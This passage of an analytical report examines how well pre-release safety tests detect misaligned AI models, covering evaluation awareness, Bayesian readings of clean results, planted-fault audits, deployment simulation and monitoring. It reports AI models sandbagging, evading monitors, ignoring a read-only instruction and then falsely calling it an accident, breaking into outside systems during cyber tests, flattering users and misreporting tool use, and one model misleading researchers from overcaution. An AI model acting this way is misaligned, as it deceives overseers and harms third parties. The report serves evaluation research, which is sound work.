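The theorem's conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that such a pair exists, and it follows from that assumption even if neither model can recognise a test. The theorem does not show how likely developers are to train such a model by accident. Santos-Grueiro also deliberately trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt clearly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when it did not. This shows that such a model can exist, but not that one would arise by accident.

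A toy example from the same paper shows how easily a pair could arise. An agent must cross a grid that contains pools of lava. Blue guardrails line the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in deployment they are present only half the time. One agent avoids lava in any layout. Another has learned to follow the guardrails and gets lost without them. A third takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. All three can pass all 1,000 tests, but only the first is safe.

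Santos-Grueiro accepts much of the objection that all empirical inference has this limit, noting that philosophers of science have long discussed the same problem and that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result. A thousand successful trials of a medicine are compatible with the medicine turning poisonous next year, but nobody worries about this because nothing known about chemistry would make it happen. A medicine's effects also don't depend on whether it is in a trial. If a model's behaviour depends on clues that it is being tested, more tests with the same clues won't help separate the two possibilities.

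The reply identifies a real difference, but one of degree. A model can behave differently in tests only as far as it can tell them from real use, and Santos-Grueiro derives a limit from this:

**_V_ ≤ √(2 × _I_)**

Here *V* is the largest possible difference between tests and use in the probability of any behaviour, and *I* measures how much information the clues give about whether an interaction is a test. Suppose half of a model's interactions are tests, and it can use the clues to guess correctly 55% of the time. *I* is then about 0.005 (in natural units), and *V* can be at most 10 percentage points. The difference is guaranteed to be 1 point or less only if the model can guess correctly at most about 50.5% of the time. Many serious failures occur in far fewer than 1% of uses, so a model that recognises tests only slightly better than chance could still fail in use without failing in tests.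 But the limit on *V* is only an upper bound, and a model that can recognise tests may not behave differently in them.

Developers can try to make the clues harder for a model to use. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) trained two open models so that simple probes of certain activations could no longer detect whether a model was being tested. This reduced several planted faults without measurable harm to usefulness. In some cases, though, the fault weakened while the probes could still detect the clue, and stronger training sometimes brought a fault back. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method can make test-dependent behaviour harder but can't guarantee its removal.

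### How much a clean result is worth

A test result can change the estimated probability that a model is misaligned, even if it can't give certainty. Suppose that before testing, a model has a 5% chance of hidden misalignment, meaning harmful aims it does not show openly. A clean result from the earlier test, with its 80% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate, would lower that chance to about 1.2%.

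If the detection rate were only 20%, a clean result would be much weaker evidence that a model is sound. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be misaligned, and the test would miss 40 of them. It would also give a clean result to 855 of the 950 sound models, so about 4.5% of the models with a clean result (40 of 895) would be misaligned.

In general, if *p* is the chance of misalignment before the test, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

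**chance of misalignment after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]**

| Detection rate | Chance of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 5.0% |
| 0% | 5.5% |

If an evaluation flags 10% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, a clean result is no evidence either way. If it flags a smaller share of misaligned models than that, a clean result is weak evidence of misalignment. A misaligned model that recognised every test would always pass, so it would get clean results more often than sound models, which sometimes set off false alarms.

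Evaluation awareness can move a test from the top of this table towards the bottom. If a test detects 80% of the misaligned models that don't recognise it, but three-quarters of all misaligned models recognise it and behave well, the overall detection rate falls to 20%. A clean result looks the same at either rate, so an evaluator needs separate evidence about the detection rate.

### Whether Anthropic would have caught a misaligned Mythos Preview

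Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview depends on evidence of this kind. The company distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a single, fairly consistent set of bad aims influences most of what a model does, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. It was also "moderately confident" that the model could not have hidden such goals throughout the assessment, which is a claim that *d* in the formula is high.

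Most of the support comes from tests of how well the model keeps secrets. SHADE-Arena asks a model to complete a hidden side task while a monitor watches for it. With extended reasoning, earlier Claude models almost never completed the task unnoticed, and Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. In another test, Anthropic told models never to reveal a password, and all recent Claude models eventually revealed it in long conversations. A model that can't protect a password would probably struggle to conceal its aims throughout an assessment.

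Anthropic acknowledges that these tests do not closely match the situations it is most worried about. It also notes that they put the secret in the prompt, and that a goal a model acquired in training might be easier to hide.

A more basic problem is that the evidence that Mythos Preview could not fool its evaluators comes partly from tests on which it may have sandbagged, by pretending to be bad at keeping secrets. Anthropic did not check for this by training the model on the tasks, because it thought the simplest ways of doing so would produce unrealistically good performance. It considers sandbagging unlikely because scores on the side tasks rose plausibly from one generation to the next, and the model would have had to imitate that trend, probably without writing anything about it. But Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at keeping the password secret and on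 another test of covert ability. Anthropic called this surprising but still thought sandbagging was an unlikely explanation.

A training error adds to the uncertainty. In 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, the code that assigned rewards had access to the model's written reasoning. This could have taught the model to leave some things out of what it wrote, but Anthropic does not know whether the effect was significant.

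Anthropic also tried to measure the effect of evaluation awareness directly. It suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests, then repeated various behavioural tests. If the model had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, it should now have behaved much worse. It cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. This is some of the best evidence in the assessment because it doesn't rely on the model's own statements. However, Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that was hiding something, and it did not use the method in its most realistic audits. It relied mainly on records of real work inside the company, which can't be distorted by the model recognising a test.

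The evidence as a whole makes it fairly unlikely that a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview would have gone unnoticed, since the model would have had to avoid revealing itself in many different settings. But the evidence doesn't justify a precise detection rate. Someone who thought detection rates of 80% and 20% equally plausible should use the average, 50%, and a clean result would then lower a 5% chance of misalignment to about 2.6%.

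### Audits of models with planted faults

The most direct way to estimate a detection rate is to give auditors models with known faults and count how many they catch. Anthropic reports these results:

| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| A hidden fault in Claude Haiku 3.5, which the company worked hard to make difficult to find | 1 of 1 |
| Odd behaviours that prompts told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to show | 7 of 10 |
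| Subtle misalignment in versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to undermine Anthropic, but not to hide it | 3 of 3 |
| A tendency to add bugs to code, only under conditions the audit did not create | 0 of 1 |

The total is 15 out of 19, or 79%, which is close to the better of the two detection rates used above. Applying that figure to Mythos Preview would be a mistake, because the identified models in the table were less capable, the auditors used different methods each time, and most of the faults were not especially well hidden. Anthropic deliberately made the fault hard to find only in the first and last rows, where its auditors caught one of two. That result is consistent with any detection rate from about 1% to 99%. Anthropic would have to catch 14 out of 14 well-hidden faults to show with 95% confidence that its audits catch more than 80% of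 them.

Anthropic reasonably argues that the miss does not contradict its claim about Mythos Preview, because the faulty model misbehaved only in particular circumstances and was not coherently misaligned. The company had already said that its audits might overlook such rare behaviour and that it expected to rely on other safeguards. Its monitoring of internal use did detect the bugs, and its checks on training data flagged the data that had caused the fault. But a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed only some of them by the time of its report.

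One of the three misses with Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks more important now than it did then. The model had quietly done poor work on research tasks, which auditors could mistake for a lack of ability. Astra did something very similar on OpenAI's safety research, and neither the monitors nor the written reasoning revealed most of it.

False alarms also matter. The auditors of the Sonnet 4.5 versions flagged neither of the two sound models included for comparison. In the Sonnet 4 exercise, however, a brief review found worrying behaviour in all four comparison models, though less than in the misaligned versions. Anthropic attributes this to how it had trained the comparison models. Such behaviour makes it harder to say what counts as a clean result.

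### Outside reviews and the starting probability

METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier arguments about Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places. According to an automated summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR agreed that the risk was low but worried that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment and that some misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected.

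METR was more critical of Anthropic's separate argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Both reviews concern Opus 4.6 or weaker models, so they are only indirect evidence about Mythos Preview. They do show that reviewers can assess an argument separately from its conclusion, and that agreeing a risk is low does not validate the test behind the claim.

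Risk can be low even when the test is weak, if misalignment was unlikely to begin with. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research seems to hold a view like this, since he doubts how far evaluation results carry over but finds the evidence against very long-term hidden goals fairly strong. If the chance of hidden misalignment before testing is 1% instead of 5%, it is about 0.9% after a clean result from a test that detects only 20% of cases. That is lower than the 1.2% that remained after a clean result from the much better test, when the starting chance was 5%.

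A low starting estimate of the chance that Mythos Preview is misaligned needs its own evidence. Some comes from the record of earlier Claude models in use. Anthropic also found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment, although it ran those experiments on Sonnet 4, a much weaker model than Mythos Preview. Evaluators must not count the same evidence twice. If they put the chance at 1% partly because Mythos Preview did well in Anthropic's audit, they can't then use the audit to lower it further.

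Mallen's evidence is also about very long-term goals, but a model can mislead people without having such goals. Astra misled researchers about its work, apparently because its training had made it overcautious. Evidence that models are not pursuing hidden plans is therefore of little use in estimating how often they mislead people.

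## Test results compared with behaviour in use

The most direct way to check a safety test is to compare its results with what the model later did. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that tests before deployment do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem they call the evaluation gap. They report that tests often seem to overstate usefulness because real tasks are more complicated. Their evidence predates December 2025, and developers have since published several detailed comparisons of their own tests with later behaviour.

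A forecast can go wrong in more than one way. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, judge forecasts by:

- coverage: whether the tests looked for every important kind of failure that later appeared;
- direction: whether they correctly showed a failure becoming more or less common than with the previous model;
- rate: how close the predicted frequency came to the observed one.

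A developer can get the direction or rate right only for failures it measures. In the next three cases, the tests fell short mainly in coverage.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI makes before an update and how this one did:

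| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly of direct harm by malicious users | No bar to release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by OpenAI's experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off |

No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process.

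The user trial is the most instructive of these checks because real people brought their own questions to it, which made it more realistic than any written test. It still failed to catch the model's tendency to please users, probably because it rewarded that tendency. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its trials use the same kind of rating to judge an update, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the trial.

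OpenAI trusted the positive metrics over its experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block launches based on such doubts, even when the metrics are good. It is still unclear how much weight these doubts deserve, because OpenAI doesn't report how often its experts have doubted updates that turned out fine.

### The 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview

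Anthropic used to let its staff work with a new model as soon as tests run during training looked satisfactory. With Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour delay before allowing the first usable version into its internal agent tools, and a team used that time to run about a dozen quick assessments. According to Anthropic's system card, these included an automated audit, checks for sandbagging, and attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights. The team also replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents.

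The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. It noticed some early signs of trouble, such as the model's tendency to claim it had completed steps when it hadn't. But according to the system card, the check missed the most concerning behaviours Anthropic eventually saw, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring.

That monitoring found some strange episodes, including one in which a user had told an earlier version of the model to take only read-only actions. The model tried to post a comment on the code-sharing site GitHub anyway, using a command that also printed a false message saying it wasn't really posting. When the system denied the command, the model claimed the attempt had been an accident.

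Such behaviour was very rare, which partly explains why the check missed it. Attempts to get round restrictions appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs, and clearly dishonest acts in fewer than one in 500,000. By the rule of three, testers would need at least about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one attempt to get round restrictions, and about 1.5 million for the same chance of seeing a clearly dishonest act.

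Anthropic gives other reasons. The worst behaviour came in long tasks, and very long tasks are hard for its automated auditor to simulate convincingly. A small group of testers couldn't reproduce the variety of work the whole staff would bring. More testers would have helped, but would have exposed more of the company to a model nobody had yet checked. The testers had only a day, so they looked mostly for blatant faults.

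The check did better on its main question. Anthropic's later monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running strategic deception, so the finding about coherent goals held up as far as Anthropic could tell from the monitoring. The think tank IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. The team had cleared one of these earlier versions for internal use. The final model was greatly improved, though not entirely free of reckless or deceptive behaviour.

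### Evaluations that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models had acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests. The causes were different:

| Who disclosed it | How the models reached the internet | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave a sealed environment | Breached Hugging Face |
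| Anthropic | A partner's test environment had internet access by mistake | Gained unauthorised access to outside systems |
| AISI | The testers gave the model access deliberately | Took a series of unauthorised actions |

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that in six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). AISI's case involved Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

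Anthropic later found that its first search had missed some transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, so the total is four incidents in seven runs.

In all of these runs, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but not which systems it was allowed to attack. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it.

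Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which sounds reassuring. But the figure probably has more to do with how rarely the conditions came together than with how careful the models were. In the later assessment, Anthropic recreated those conditions in a simulation, with a task that had no permitted solution. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into another party's system:

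| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the auditing software tries to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often an agent in normal use meets an impossible task with unclear limits. Even if the 82% and the one in 23,500 are both accurate, a customer couldn't use either to predict how often Mythos 5 will misbehave in their own work.

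#### Why Anthropic's earlier tests gave no warning

Anthropic says its audits before release did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed evidence about whether it was real.

Testing had given weak evidence of the problem before release, though. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that taught the model to stop when it met a legitimate obstacle and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. As with GPT-4o, the developer released a model on strong evidence that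 people preferred it, despite weak evidence of a problem.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had said it believed the systems were simulated. Anthropic later changed its mind about the cause and decided it had relied too heavily on what Claude said. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

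Claude Opus 4.7 responded to evidence that it lacked permission. It had already recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed access. In reruns from points in its transcript, it continued to engage with the company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on the system forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. A firm note in the model's instructions cut it to zero. For this model, one extra sentence in the original prompt might have prevented the incident.

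### When the test is itself dangerous

Safety tests of capable agents can now harm people who have nothing to do with the tests, which often run without the safeguards that would protect those people in normal use. Anthropic and AISI, for example, had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as is usual in tests of hacking ability.

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But stricter isolation can make a test less realistic, and an agent that realises it is being tested may behave differently.

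Claude seems more likely to do harm when it believes that a situation is simulated. In the recreated exercise, whenever one of the models took a severely harmful action, it had expressed a belief that something about the situation was fake. The belief was correct, so Anthropic can't tell how far the results would carry over to a real network. In the real incident, Mythos 5 had reached the same conclusion and was wrong. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this conclusion when unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

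AISI avoids the problem by giving models real internet access, which is as realistic as a test can be, but this meant that Mythos 5 took its unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. In the meantime, it has added monitors that halt a run when a model probes the edge of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The test can be fairly realistic up to that point, but testers don't see what the model would have done next.

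### Forecasts built from real conversations

Those three cases attracted attention because something went wrong, so they can't show how often tests get things right. For that, somebody has to write down forecasts and score all of them, as Williams and colleagues did with a method called deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
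2. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use an AI grader to count how often these replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and observed failure rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, so if a failure happens 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

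Deployment simulation was better at predicting whether a rate of misbehaviour would rise or fall than OpenAI's usual tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the usual tests 7 times, about as often as guessing would. The sample is small, but it suggests that a set of difficult prompts can be useful for finding faults and still be a poor guide to whether a new model is better than the old one.

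The results on exact rates are less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the simulation with the simplest forecast, that each rate would be the same as for the previous model.

| Simulation compared with | Categories | Simulation closer |
|---|---|---|
| The usual tests | 9 | 6 |
| Previous model's rates, all categories | 20 | 11 |
| Previous model's rates, where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 11 | 8 |
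| Previous model's rates, where it changed by less | 9 | 3 |

Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The high correlation is therefore less remarkable than it looks, because each kind of misbehaviour tends to stay roughly as common as it was before. The simulation did well where rates had changed, but a developer learns which rates changed only after release. Its clear advantage over a forecast of no change is that it can warn developers of a rise.

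The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated set-up and the real product. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If so, better engineering could remove much of the error.

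Calculator hacking is also the best evidence on coverage. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and it is the only new kind of misalignment the researchers know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. When they ran the method on GPT-5.1 retrospectively, an automated search of the simulated replies found it. OpenAI could therefore have found it before release, but one success with a fairly common fault is little evidence that the method would find rarer ones.

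All these figures warrant caution. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but the method included a change made after that model's release, and the forecasts for earlier models were entirely retrospective. The same grader produced both the predicted and the observed rates, so if it misses some kind of harm, that harm will be missing from both rates and the forecast will still look accurate.

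#### What the method would have caught

The simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and the dishonest acts Anthropic found in early versions of Mythos Preview were rarer than that. Ordinary chats also wouldn't have contained the broken hacking exercises that led to the cybersecurity incidents. The simulation might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, which was common enough for users to notice within days, but only if somebody had told the grader to treat excessive agreement as a fault.

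Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their next step depends on what their tools return. Giving an unreleased agent real tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses, using the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and read-only access to some services. A model asked to tell real from simulated work picked the simulated version as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5% when it had them, almost exactly what guessing would give. These tests covered coding by OpenAI's own employees, so they don't show that the method works for agents that handle money or medical records.

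#### Forecasts by outsiders

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat results also predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for chats two or three years out of date, and would give a regulator or university a rough independent check.

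Public chat data is much less useful for predicting failures in agents than in chatbots. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked separately at six kinds of failure in agents' work, such as misreporting what the model has finished. Prediction errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Most conversations in the public WildChat dataset are short and involve no tools, so they seldom create the situations in which such failures happen. Outsiders can therefore check a developer's claims about a chatbot fairly well, but not claims about an agent, which can do more damage.

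Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies, and the order of 11 models almost matched their order on Petri, an Anthropic test that uses invented high-stakes scenarios. This might mean that everyday chats reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may instead mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. Under either explanation, the match would not show that Petri predicts serious failures in use.

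### What monitoring catches, and when

Monitoring can find failures that are too rare or unusual to show up in tests before release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to read how users respond and work out what went wrong, including kinds of failure that nobody had listed. This method depends on users reacting badly, so it would work well for wrong answers that annoy them but less well for flattery they enjoy.

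The time that monitoring takes varies enormously:

| Failure | Began | Developer found it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 |

OpenAI responded quickly, changing GPT-4o's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and the next day starting a rollback that took about 24 hours. But the update had already reached all of ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback stopped further harm but couldn't undo any impulsive decisions users had already made.

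Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months because nobody was looking for them. Anthropic already had the transcripts, and it found the first three incidents within about a day of starting to search. It also couldn't rely on the victims to report the intrusions, since the two organisations it managed to reach in July had not detected them.

Faster review after the event would have prevented only some of the damage. The malicious package was online for less than an hour before the registry's security systems removed it, and by then the 15 systems had installed it. To prevent harm that happens this quickly, a monitor has to block an action before the agent carries it out.

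Anthropic tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. These monitors included the classifier in its coding product, which can block an action before it happens, and a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards.

| Model involved | Actions the classifier would have blocked | Monitor that reads transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Would probably have missed it |
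| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Would have caught it |
| Internal research model | 7% | Would have caught it |

The transcript monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the rate rose to about 50%. The research model's written reasoning, however, revealed the incident, because the model had acknowledged the harm it caused. A developer would therefore do better to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and accept the extra false alarms.

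Anthropic says its new blocking monitors catch these behaviours reliably. But it built them after the July incidents, so success on those transcripts is weak evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar kind of failure. Its cyber classifiers would also have stopped all three incidents, but they flag so much legitimate security work that Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests. Customers who do security work may want the classifiers switched off for the same reason, and would then lose that protection.
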